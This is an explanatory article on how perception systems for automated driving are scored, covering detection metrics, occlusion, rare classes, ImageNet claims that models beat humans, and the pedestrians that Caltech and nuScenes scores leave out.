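# Perception systems that beat humans on benchmarks but miss safety-critical cases: how to evaluate them

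## What perception systems do and how they are scored

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of what surrounds a machine. In a car with automated driving, the description goes to the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. If the description leaves out a person, the planner will pick a path as though that person were not there.

Researchers compare perception systems on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of images, correct answers marked by human annotators (the "ground truth"), and a rule for turning a system's errors into a score. The best models outscore people on some benchmarks. A system with a high score can still make errors that would kill someone, mostly because of how the benchmark produces the score.

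A camera on a car traveling at 55 km/h down a city street captures a single frame. An adult is walking a terrier on the sidewalk, and another adult is waiting at a crossing. A road worker in a jacket with reflective strips stands beside a trench. A child is stepping out between two parked vans, with only the head and chest visible. A school bus has stopped farther along the street.

A child who looks small in a car's camera image may be only seconds away. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2009) presents a benchmark made from about ten hours of video shot from a car in Los Angeles. With the camera they used, a person 1.8 meters tall who appears *h* pixels high is roughly 1800/*h* meters away. At 55 km/h, the car would reach such a person in 1.5 seconds if they appear 80 pixels high, and in 4 seconds if they appear 30 pixels high. By the same geometry, a child 1.2 meters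 tall who appears 40 pixels high is 30 meters, or two seconds, away.

### Labels, boxes and matches

A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list by scoring every label and returning the one with the highest score. It is usually judged by accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Given the whole street frame, a classifier might return "minivan", which could count as correct but would be useless to the planner.

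For each object it finds in a scene, a detector returns a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses the object. To score a detector, the benchmark's software matches these boxes to the ones annotators drew. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Benchmarks usually accept a match when the IoU exceeds 0.5.

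That rule affects how detections of partly hidden people are scored. In the benchmark by Dollár and colleagues, annotators draw a box around the person's whole body, estimating the hidden parts, and the software matches detections against this full box. Suppose the child's full box is 16 pixels wide and 40 high. A detector that boxes only the visible head and chest, 16 by 18 pixels, has an IoU of 288/640, or 0.45. The benchmark counts two errors, a missed child and a false alarm (a detection where there is no such object). A full-size box that is 2 pixels too far right and 4 too low shares 504 of the 776 pixels the two boxes cover together, an IoU of 0.65, and counts as correct.

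Each person can match only one box. If a detector places two boxes on the road worker, the second counts as a false alarm, even though it would hardly affect a planner.

### One threshold, many scores

Detectors produce many low-confidence boxes, so engineers set a confidence threshold, and the system discards any box below it. The table lists the "person" boxes that an imaginary detector might return for the street, from most to least confident. In each row, precision is the share of boxes down to that row that are correct, and recall is the share of the four real people that those boxes have found.

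| What the box covers | Confidence | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with the terrier | 0.96 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Adult at the crossing | 0.91 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tree trunk | 0.62 | false alarm | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Road worker | 0.48 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mannequin in a shop window | 0.30 | false alarm | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Traffic light | 0.22 | false alarm | 0.50 | 0.75 |
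| Child between the vans | 0.15 | correct | 0.57 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps three boxes and misses both the worker and the child. The miss rate, which is one minus recall, is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the miss rate falls to zero, but there are three false alarms, any of which might make the car brake unnecessarily. The detector did produce a box for the child, but whether the planner receives it depends on the threshold an engineer chooses.

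Average precision does not depend on a single confidence threshold. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where the precision at each level of recall is the best that the detector achieves at that recall or higher. Here each person accounts for a quarter of the recall, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57), or 0.83. The calculation does not depend on which person has the lowest confidence, so the result would be the same if the child had a confidence of 0.96 and the adult with the terrier had 0.15.

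Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all the object classes in a benchmark, often multiplied by 100. Some 3D detection benchmarks replace the IoU rule with a limit on the distance between the centers of the predicted and labeled boxes, but the rest of the calculation is similar.

### The log-average miss rate

Research on pedestrian detection mostly uses a different summary. Precision depends on how many people are present, so a detector that raises one false alarm per image has high precision in a crowd and very low precision on an empty road. Dollár and colleagues argue that the number of false alarms a car can tolerate has a limit that does not depend on how crowded the street is. They therefore plot the miss rate against false positives per image, which is the total number of false alarms divided by the number of images.

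In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) sorted the errors of a leading detector of the time, set to allow 0.1 false positives per image. On a test set of 4,024 images, it produced 402 false alarms and 148 misses. The most common false alarms were on background objects, mainly vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. A detector running at this setting on every frame of 30-frames-per-second video would raise about three false alarms each second. Software that follows objects from frame to frame can discard many of them before they reach the planner.

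The log-average miss rate condenses the whole curve into one figure. It is the geometric mean of the miss rate at nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1:

$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right), \qquad f_i = 10^{-2+(i-1)/4}$$

Here $f_i$ is the *i*-th level (0.01, 0.018, 0.032, 0.056, 0.1, 0.18, 0.32, 0.56 and 1) and $m_i$ is the miss rate at that level. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) measures each $m_i$ at the threshold where the number of false positives per image is closest to $f_i$ without exceeding it.

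Suppose a detector's nine miss rates are 50, 40, 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8 and 6 percent. The natural logarithms of 0.50, 0.40 and so on add up to −16.08. Dividing by nine gives −1.787, and the exponential of that is 0.167, so the log-average miss rate, where lower is better, is 16.7 percent. The ordinary average would be 21.2 percent.

Two properties of this score matter for safety. First, it is a geometric mean, so it responds to proportional changes in the miss rates. Halving the 50 percent miss rate to 25 lowers the score to 15.5 percent, and so does halving the 6 percent miss rate to 3, although the first change finds 25 more people in every hundred and the second finds three more. Second, the score covers only a fixed range of false alarms per image. If the street frame were typical of its test set, the threshold low enough to keep the child's box would produce three false alarms per image,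 which is outside that range. The child would then count as missed at all nine levels, as if the detector had produced no box.

A car's detector runs at one threshold, but the benchmark score averages results over nine. Feifel and colleagues found that averaged scores put less weight on the low thresholds at which a detector misses the fewest nearby pedestrians. Benchmarks also ignore some people, such as those less than 20 pixels high, so detecting or missing them does not affect the score.

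### Hidden people, rare classes and slices

An object is occluded when something else hides part of it. Dollár and colleagues measure occlusion as the hidden share of a person's full box, and call 1 to 35 percent partial and 35 to 80 percent heavy. The child between the vans, with 55 percent hidden, is heavily occluded. Occlusion is common on city streets. In their video, more than 70 percent of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame and 19 percent in every frame. The hidden part was usually the lower body, since most things that block the view are low.

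Other cases are hard because there are few examples of them. Driving data is long-tailed, meaning that a few classes, such as cars and adult pedestrians, supply most of the examples, while many others appear only occasionally. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, the most common class has 1,670 times as many annotations as the least common, according to Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, also tests detectors from 2026 in its revised version. One of these, which combines camera images with laser scans, reached a mean average precision of 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Its mean over all classes was 47.1, far from its score on either group. The paper's own method did better, with 80.7 on common classes and 29.2 on rare ones.

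An evaluator can look for such gaps by scoring slices, which are subsets of the test cases that share a property, such as children at night or workers in reflective clothing. An overall score can hide failures on a small group. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 people, including 20 half-hidden children, and a detector misses 500 people, including all 20 children. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent. If it were improved to detect all 20 children, the overall rate would drop only to 4.8 percent, a change few readers of a results table would notice, while the miss rate on the slice would drop from 100 percent to zero.

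### Fine-grained and safety-critical distinctions

Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier is a fine-grained distinction, a choice between closely similar categories. Chiu (2024) explains in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* that such choices are hard because the differences between categories are small, while members of the same category vary a good deal with age, season and surroundings. A safety-critical distinction is one where a wrong answer can lead to injury or death. A distinction can have either property without the other.

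The car can safely get a fine distinction like the terrier's breed wrong, but an error on a coarse one, such as whether there is a person between the vans, could be fatal. Ma and colleagues argue that it is better to detect a child and label it an adult than to miss the child entirely, and they propose a supplementary score that gives partial credit for the milder error. That error may still be dangerous if a planner predicts that adults will wait at the curb and children will run.

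Some classes are hard to tell apart, and confusing them can be deadly, as with mushrooms. Picek (2025) points out in *FungiTastic* that mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one can kill, while the reverse mistake at worst leaves the forager with no mushrooms. Scoring rules for classifiers still usually penalize every error equally. An earlier version of *FungiTastic* (2024) notes this and proposes unequal penalties.

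It can be hard, even for a person, to tell whether a stopped school bus is letting children off, because it looks much like one that is merely standing there, apart from some lights and an extended stop arm. In January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. By November, the US road safety regulator had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

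Skill at distinguishing fine categories might carry over to finding people, since both tasks can build on the same pretrained networks. Feifel and colleagues, for example, started all 44 of their pedestrian detectors from networks trained on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. But a classifier usually gets a photograph in which the object is large and in full view, whereas a pedestrian detector may have to find a child who occupies a few hundred pixels beside a van.

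Good results on cropped images have misled researchers before. Many early pedestrian detectors ran a classifier over small windows of the image, and researchers often scored them on cropped pictures of people. When Dollár and colleagues tested such detectors on whole images, the ranking changed. Two of the algorithms had been relying on artifacts at the edges of the crops. At one false positive per image, the original version of one missed 85 percent of the people in whole images, and a corrected version missed 50 percent.

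Anyone evaluating a perception system needs to know when a high score on fine-grained distinctions is also evidence that it makes safety-critical distinctions well.

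## Checking a claim that a model beats humans

The best-known claim that computers recognize images better than people concerns ImageNet, where the human error rate of about 5 percent is one person's score on 1,500 images. A textbook chapter, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives this as the error rate of a trained human and names ResNet, a 2015 network, as the first to beat it, but two other systems had done so earlier that year.

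### One person and 1,500 images

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year on a subset of ImageNet's more than 14 million labeled photographs. The subset had 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds and 590 inanimate objects. A few describe people, such as "groom" and "scuba diver", but there is no class for a pedestrian or a child. A photograph of a standing person wearing sunglasses can have "sunglasses" as its correct label.

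Each photograph had one correct label, and a system could give five answers. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five answers are wrong. The winning system's top-5 error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) gave people the same task as the networks. A web page showed each person a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class, and the person picked five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know that the right class was on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who practiced first. One practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images at about a minute each and got 5.1 percent wrong. The other practiced on 100 images, then labeled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong.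 GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, did worse than the first person on the same images, with 6.8 percent wrong, and better than the second, with 5.8 percent wrong.

People later treated the 5.1 percent as human performance in general. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labeling page, had described it more narrowly, as what "our best annotators" reached "after a lot of training".

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, combined six networks and reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent, the first published result below the human figure. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, soon reported 4.82 percent. ResNet reached 3.57 percent later that year, and the last winner, in 2017, reached 2.25 percent. He, Zhang and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Their system made no errors on 113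 classes, but its error rate on the class "letter opener" was 49 percent, and it failed on images that people find easy, especially where the answer depended on context.

The person's 5.1 percent error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so its 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500), or 1.1 percentage points. The person's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 percent. Both of the early 2015 results fall inside that range.

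The choice of person mattered more. The two people often erred on different images. If an image counts as correct when either of them got it right, their error on the 204 images they both labeled was 2.4 percent, though that rate rests on only five errors. Models had already beaten the second person in 2014, but they didn't beat the first until 2015 or the pair until 2017.

### What each side got wrong

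Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by cause. The person made 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 102. The table gives the main causes.

| Cause of error | Person | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar categories, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Person did not know the class existed | 18 | n/a |
| Too few example pictures to learn the class | 4 | n/a |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
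| Object very small or thin | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a filter | 1 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |

The first two rows account for 46 of the person's errors, or six in ten, and these errors have more to do with knowing breeds and class names than with eyesight. Without them, the person's error rate would be 2.0 percent. GoogLeNet's would still be 6.3 percent without its seven fine-grained errors, because many of its failures were on pictures the person had no trouble with, such as a small ant on the stem of a flower.

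GoogLeNet is obsolete, and later networks handle small objects far better. But the comparison shows how a system can do worse than a person on everyday objects and still come close overall, because it is better at telling terrier breeds apart.

### Five people and a second test set

The top-5 score is also too generous. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that can recognize a turtle can list all five and always be marked correct. Top-1 accuracy, which allows one answer, is too strict. A photograph labeled "desk" may also show a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug, all of them ImageNet classes, and a system that answers "laptop" is marked wrong.

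In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) instead measured multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that correctly describes something in the photograph. Three of them checked 182,597 predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images to establish which labels were valid. About 18 percent of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label.

They then tested five people, all authors of the paper. The five practiced on a separate pool of images, with drills on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and then each labeled 2,000 images over 28 days. Half of these images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. While labeling, the five could consult 100 example pictures per class and a guide of about 400 pages that they had written themselves.

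| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Least accurate person overall | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Most accurate person overall | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Five years after the first claims of superhuman accuracy, the best of five people still outscored the best model, and on objects all five did. The model's accuracy also fell by 5.9 points on ImageNetV2, a dataset meant to reproduce the original, while none of the people lost as much as one point.

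All five people misclassified ten of the images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

Three of the five people had seen the test images months earlier while preparing the labels, which might have helped them. The other two had not, and both scored above the best model, one by only 0.2 points.

### Which mistakes remain

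Models have since closed most of this gap. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake that two leading models made on the 20,000 ImageNet images with multi-label answers. Five reviewers examined 676 of one model's answers that the benchmark had scored as wrong, and judged 298 of them to be correct, unclear or the result of a bad label. One of these was for an image of an unbaked bagel, which the benchmark labeled "dough" and the model labeled "bagel".

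The second model scored 98.6 percent on the 1,000 ImageNet images that Shankar and colleagues had given to people. The best person scored 97.4 percent under the revised labels. The model's entire advantage over this person came from living things, where it scored 98.4 percent and the person 95.4. On objects, the person scored 99.0 percent and the model 98.8. The sample has about one image per class, so the gap is about 12 images for living things and one for objects.

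Of the better model's remaining mistakes, 36 percent were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. For the first model the share was 41 percent, and one of those major mistakes was labeling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues proposed a separate test, ImageNet-M, made up of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. A good model should score close to 100 percent on it. CoCa, one of the best classifiers of the time, got 42 of the 68 right.

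*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of review and applies it to 962 models. The software treats mix-ups between similar classes as minor, identifies a few other familiar types of error, and counts the rest as severe. As models became more accurate, severe errors fell faster than total errors. This is the best evidence in favor of ImageNet accuracy as a general measure, since scores could in principle have risen only because models got better at telling dog breeds apart.

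Progress was uneven, though, and severe errors made up a larger share of all errors on objects than on living things. In the best models, up to 15 percent of the errors on objects came from spurious correlations, where a model names something that often appears in similar scenes but is absent from the picture. For example, a model answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask in front of snowy mountains.

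"Severe" in this scheme does not refer to harm. Software that rates errors by similarity would probably classify confusing a poisonous mushroom with an edible lookalike as a minor error.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report scores. Seven trained annotators, helped by model predictions, judged about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong. The competition's organizers had estimated 0.3 percent from their sample of 1,500. The annotators also found that 3.8 percent of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

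On the corrected labels, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, got 91.4 percent right. Three multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, scored lower. GPT-5.4 got 77.6 percent, Qwen3-VL got 77.0 and Gemma 4 got 74.9. The correction raised each language model's score by at least five points but barely raised EVA-02's. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels can pick up the habits of the people who made them, and this helped EVA-02 score higher on the old labels.

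Volkov and colleagues did not test people, and their scores are not comparable with the 97.4 percent from 2022, which comes from other labels and a much smaller sample. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) offer an indirect comparison in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. They took images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with their trained annotators, and showed the annotators the competing answers without saying where each came from. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. This puts the model, now two years old, roughly level with careful people on the disputed images, but the test does not cover images where both made the same mistake.

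The study left out most wildlife because people without expert knowledge cannot label it reliably. In the full relabeling, a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder, an almost identical snake, which the researchers confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Ordinary people are not a useful baseline for distinctions this fine. Volkov and colleagues conclude that multimodal models now match or exceed untrained crowd workers at labeling, and that trained people working with a model do better than either alone.

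### From the harder task to the easier one

Applying a claim that a model beats humans on ImageNet to driving requires an inference. The inference is that telling 118 breeds of dog apart is harder than telling a person from a mailbox, so a model that beats people at the first task must be at least as good as people at the second.

This reasoning is usually sound when applied to two people. Someone who can name the terriers can almost certainly spot a child in the road. People have similar eyes, brains and everyday experience, so they mostly find the same tasks hard and learn the easy ones first.

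Different things can be hard for models and for people. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the five people were on average 3.3 points more accurate on objects than on all classes together, while the best model was half a point less accurate on objects. Difficulty for a model depends heavily on its training examples. ImageNet supplies about 1,200 training images per class, so a breed of dog may well be easier for a model than a half-hidden child if the training data contain only a few dozen such children.

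Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, describe an experiment in which a model's lead over people disappeared after a trivial change. People and a neural network had to decide whether a drawing contained a closed outline among scattered line segments. The network was right 99.95 percent of the time and the people 88.4 percent. When the researchers changed the width or color of the lines without retraining the network, its accuracy dropped almost to chance. People scored 90.5 percent when the lines were white instead of black.

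The first result does not show that the network had learned what a closed outline is. Funke and colleagues also trained a second network that could use only small patches of the drawing, 33 pixels on a side. It reached nearly 90 percent because a short line with a loose end was usually enough to identify an open outline. The first network seems to have relied on other cues, but neither network had to follow the outline around to score high.

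The framing of a picture can also reverse a ranking. Volkov and colleagues cropped tightly around every labeled object and retested the models. EVA-02 fell from 91.4 to 58.0 percent, and Gemma 4 fell from 75.4 to 59.7, which put Gemma 4 slightly ahead. Some drop was to be expected because many of the crops show small or secondary objects, but the change in order could not be seen from scores on whole photographs.

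The inference is partly right. Peychev and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to make fewer severe errors, so the score is a reasonable first guide to which of two networks is the better starting point. The advantage over people is also real in jobs that depend on knowing many categories, such as sorting wildlife photographs. In a car, it might help with the hundreds of kinds of road sign. It does not help with the child between the vans, because any driver knows what a child is and the difficulty is seeing enough of the child in time.

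One objection is that a failure on an odd test may reveal little about what a system can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what someone does on a given occasion, and competence, the underlying ability. A person who mixes up two terriers may see well but have no interest in dogs, and a network that fails on an unusual drawing may likewise have more ability than that test shows. The distinction matters when asking whether machines see as people do, but it matters less for safety, because a planner can use only what the detector reports at the time.

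### Questions to put to the claim

A claim that a model beats humans depends on which humans took the test, but papers may omit how many took part or how skilled they were, according to guidance from Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022). Pay and time pressure also matter. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on abstract visual puzzles, presents its average as the typical result for an online worker paid at a given rate, and cautions against treating it as a measure of human ability. Comparing machines with an idealized human is the opposite mistake, a bias discussed in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The best of five researchers with a 400-page guide is a demanding standard for identifying dog breeds, while an attentive ordinary driver is a more useful baseline for a car.

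A comparison should account for how much training and time each side had. Funke and colleagues advise researchers to make conditions as equal as they can and to spell out the differences that remain. In the ImageNet studies, people could look at 13 or 100 example pictures per class, while the models had trained on more than a thousand. The people had far more time than the models. Those tested by Shankar and colleagues took a median of 26 seconds per image, in which a car at 55 km/h covers about 400 meters. A driver may have only two seconds, but sees a moving scene and knows how pedestrians tend to behave. A human baseline from still photographs could therefore be too high or too low for driving.

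A comparison between a model and humans favors the model if the test images come from the same source as its training images, as ImageNetV2 showed. An evaluator should ask for results on a second set that someone else collected, and on versions of the test with changes that would not bother a person, such as different lighting or a different camera.

A difference of two or three points between a model and a person means little unless both answered in the same format and were scored against the same labels. Kisel and colleagues gave the same 31,250 images to a multimodal model, LLaVA-OneVision, in two ways. It scored 52.8 percent when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 class names, and 70.6 percent when it could answer freely and software matched the answer to the nearest class. In multiple-choice tests, wrong options that resembled the right one lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points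 compared with random ones.

A person and a model can have the same error rate but make very different errors, so the evaluator needs to compare their results image by image. On the 1,500 images from 2014, the person and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 and both wrong on 30. Only the person was right on 72, and only GoogLeNet was right on 46. For a safety case, the 72 images that only GoogLeNet got wrong matter most, and someone should look at each one to see what the model missed. The same comparison would be useful in pedestrian detection, where researchers have also measured a human baseline, and in studies that compare image models with radiologists.

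## Finding what a benchmark score leaves out

In 2023 a detector beat the human baseline on the Caltech pedestrian detection benchmark by a hundredth of a percentage point. Dollár and colleagues made the benchmark from video of Los Angeles streets. Neither the detector's score nor the human baseline covers heavily occluded people, whom detectors miss far more often than people in plain view.

### Two experts and 4,024 frames

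Zhang and colleagues measured the human baseline in 2016 to find out how much detectors could still improve. They asked experts in the field to find the pedestrians in the 4,024 test frames. The frames appeared in random order, without the surrounding video, because most detectors also work from one image at a time. For each pedestrian, the experts drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box of fixed proportions.

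As a check, two annotators both labeled about a tenth of the frames, and their results differed by one box. A tenth of the frames contains about 100 of the pedestrians who count toward the benchmark's main score, so one box is a difference of about 1 percent.

The experts had a log-average miss rate of 5.6 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for Checkerboards, the best detector published by mid-2015. At about 95 percent recall, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts.

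Many of the experts' apparent errors were errors in the benchmark's labels. The original annotators had drawn boxes in some frames and let software fill in the frames between. The software did not allow for people bobbing up and down as they walk, so many boxes were slightly out of place. The labels also missed some people and included boxes with no person in them. Zhang and colleagues had annotators relabel the test set, this time letting them watch the whole video and revise their work. Against the corrected labels, the experts' score improved from 5.6 to 0.88 percent and Checkerboards' from 18.5 to 15.8 percent.

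The corrected labels are not independent of the human baseline, because the annotators kept an expert's box wherever it needed no correction. This gives the experts an advantage, mainly in how closely their boxes match the labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against using the baseline to compare results at different overlap thresholds. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the advantage is probably small.

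The experts also saw only still frames. The 0.88 percent mostly measures how often they disagreed with people who could watch the video, so it may understate how well an attentive driver would do.

### The detector that beat the baseline

In *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023) present LSFM, a detector designed to be fast and accurate. It scored 0.87 percent on the corrected labels, and they describe it as the first to beat the human baseline.

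According to *Imagine the Unseen* (2024), a paper on detecting occluded pedestrians, the part of the test set behind this score contains 1,014 people, so a miss rate of 0.87 percent means missing about nine of them. The score averages the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels. If a detector that misses nine people at every level missed one more at a single level, its score would rise by about 1.2 percent of its value, enough to turn 0.87 into 0.88. Khan and colleagues also retrained LSFM from scratch, and that version scored 1.0 percent, slightly worse than the experts.

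The comparison uses only daytime video and covers only the "reasonable" subset, meaning pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and at least 65 percent visible. *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019) calls this subset the standard benchmark in almost all pedestrian detection research, so a Caltech score quoted without explanation usually refers to it.

Khan and colleagues also report results for heavily occluded pedestrians, who are 20 to 65 percent visible. LSFM's best score on this group is 19.5 percent, from the version that scored 1.0 percent on the reasonable subset, but they give no human score for comparison. In 2016 the experts beat the detectors of the time on every subset that Zhang and colleagues tried, at the usual overlap threshold. A claim that a current detector is better than people at finding heavily occluded pedestrians would require testing both on the same pedestrians.

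### Pedestrians too small or too hidden to count

It makes sense to leave out tiny figures because the same error in position lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. In an earlier example, a detection 2 pixels too far right and 4 too low still matched a box 16 pixels wide and 40 high, with an IoU of 0.65. For a person half that size, in a box 8 by 20 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 96/224, or 0.43, and the benchmark counts both a miss and a false alarm. An annotator can easily be off by a few pixels, so scores on very small people partly measure the quality of the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that small figures are hard for detectors mainly because they have so few pixels, and that blur and low contrast made little difference.

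But the 50-pixel limit removes people whom a car needs to see. With the Caltech camera, an adult 1.8 meters tall is 50 pixels high at 36 meters, and a child 1.2 meters tall is 50 pixels high at 24 meters. Feifel and colleagues give a formula for the distance at which an automatic emergency brake must react:

$$d = d_s + d_v + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + v\,t$$

Here $d_s$ is a safety margin of 2 meters, $d_v$ is the 4 meters between the car's rear axle and its front, $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tires and road, $g$ is 9.81 m/s², and $t$ is a processing time of 0.4 seconds. The last two terms are rounded up to whole meters. With a cautious friction value of 0.3, the distance is 22 meters at 30 km/h and 53 meters at 55 km/h. With a value of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, the distance at 55 km/h falls to 30 meters.

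At 30 meters, where the car should start braking, the child is 40 pixels high in the Caltech camera's image, too small to count toward the score. The child starts to count at 24 meters. Caltech's images are only 640 by 480 pixels, and the same child would be more pixels high in a sharper camera's image. When a benchmark has a limit in pixels, an evaluator should convert it to meters for the camera that took the pictures and compare it with the car's stopping distance.

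The visibility limit exists because annotators have to guess where the hidden parts of a person are. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to imagine the head and feet when they could not see them. On Caltech, the limit removes 273 heavily occluded people and leaves 1,014. On the validation set of CityPersons, a benchmark recorded in European cities, it removes 733 and leaves 1,579, so the usual score excludes nearly a third of these pedestrians.

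*Imagine the Unseen* shows the combined effect of both limits. Its detector, FeatComp++, scored 7.4 percent on the reasonable subset of the CityPersons test set. It scored 34.9 percent on a subset that included everyone at least 20 pixels high and at least 20 percent visible.

Subset names do not always mean the same thing. Feifel and colleagues define "heavy" occlusion on CityPersons as people less than 65 percent visible, including those almost completely hidden, and list a score of 49.3 percent for the CSP detector. *Imagine the Unseen* re-scored published detectors on people 20 to 65 percent visible, and CSP got 40.6 percent. Most of the nine-point difference probably comes from the definitions. A table that copies scores from several papers may mix the two definitions.

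Benchmarks that use laser scanners have similar limits. The nuScenes detection task does not score pedestrians more than 40 meters from the car, or objects that no laser or radar signal reached. Annotators have little data for placing a 3D box around an object no signal reached. A child completely hidden behind a van is one such object. No detector could be expected to find that child in a single frame, but the child still matters when the planner sets the car's speed for passing the van.

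### Ignored regions and missing classes

Under an ignore rule, the scoring software counts certain things neither for nor against the detector. In the corrected Caltech labels, annotators marked ignore regions around crowds, around posters and statues that look like people, and anywhere they could not rule out that a person was present. Without these regions, the software would score detectors against guesses, since no one can say where each person's box should be in a dense crowd, and a detector that reports a person in a dark doorway may be right. Some of the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues found for the Checkerboards detector arose because the original annotators had not marked such regions.

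As a result, a detector that finds nobody in a crowd at a crossing can get the same score as one that finds everyone. Scoring software usually also ignores people outside the chosen subset, so a person who is 60 percent visible doesn't count on the reasonable subset, even if they are close to the car. Feifel and colleagues show a CityPersons image of pedestrians crossing directly in front of the car, where the reasonable subset leaves out one of the nearest.

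An evaluator can check for this by drawing the ignored boxes and regions on the test images and looking at the ones in the car's path. It also helps to report the miss rate together with the number of people the software ignored.

A benchmark's class list can also leave people out of the score. Annotators labeled 23 kinds of object in nuScenes, but the detection task scores only ten classes. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers are all "pedestrian", so the score does not show whether a detector misses children more often than adults. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices such as scooters are not in any of the ten classes, and the scoring software discards their labels. Missing a person in a wheelchair therefore does not change a detector's score, but reporting that person as a pedestrian counts as a false alarm because no label matches the box.

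The list is short because rare objects give unreliable scores. nuScenes has so few wheelchairs that a score for them would depend mostly on luck, and a detector could hardly learn the class from the training data. Leaving them out makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but a car will still meet people in wheelchairs, so anyone using nuScenes to judge a car's perception has to test for them separately.

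### Averages over people and classes

Even when a benchmark counts everyone, a small group can account for most of the misses. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of 950 pedestrians in plain view and 20 percent of 50 occluded pedestrians. On average, it misses 9.5 of the first group and 10 of the second, for an overall miss rate of 1.95 percent. Occluded people make up 5 percent of the test set but just over half of the misses. If the benchmark filters them out, the miss rate is 1 percent.

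The results from *Imagine the Unseen* follow this pattern. On Caltech, FeatComp++ had a log-average miss rate of 2.75 percent on the reasonable subset, 24.55 percent on heavily occluded people and 7.91 percent on both together. Log-average miss rates don't combine exactly as plain miss rates do, but treating them as plain miss rates implies that the heavily occluded fifth of the pedestrians accounts for about 70 percent of the misses.

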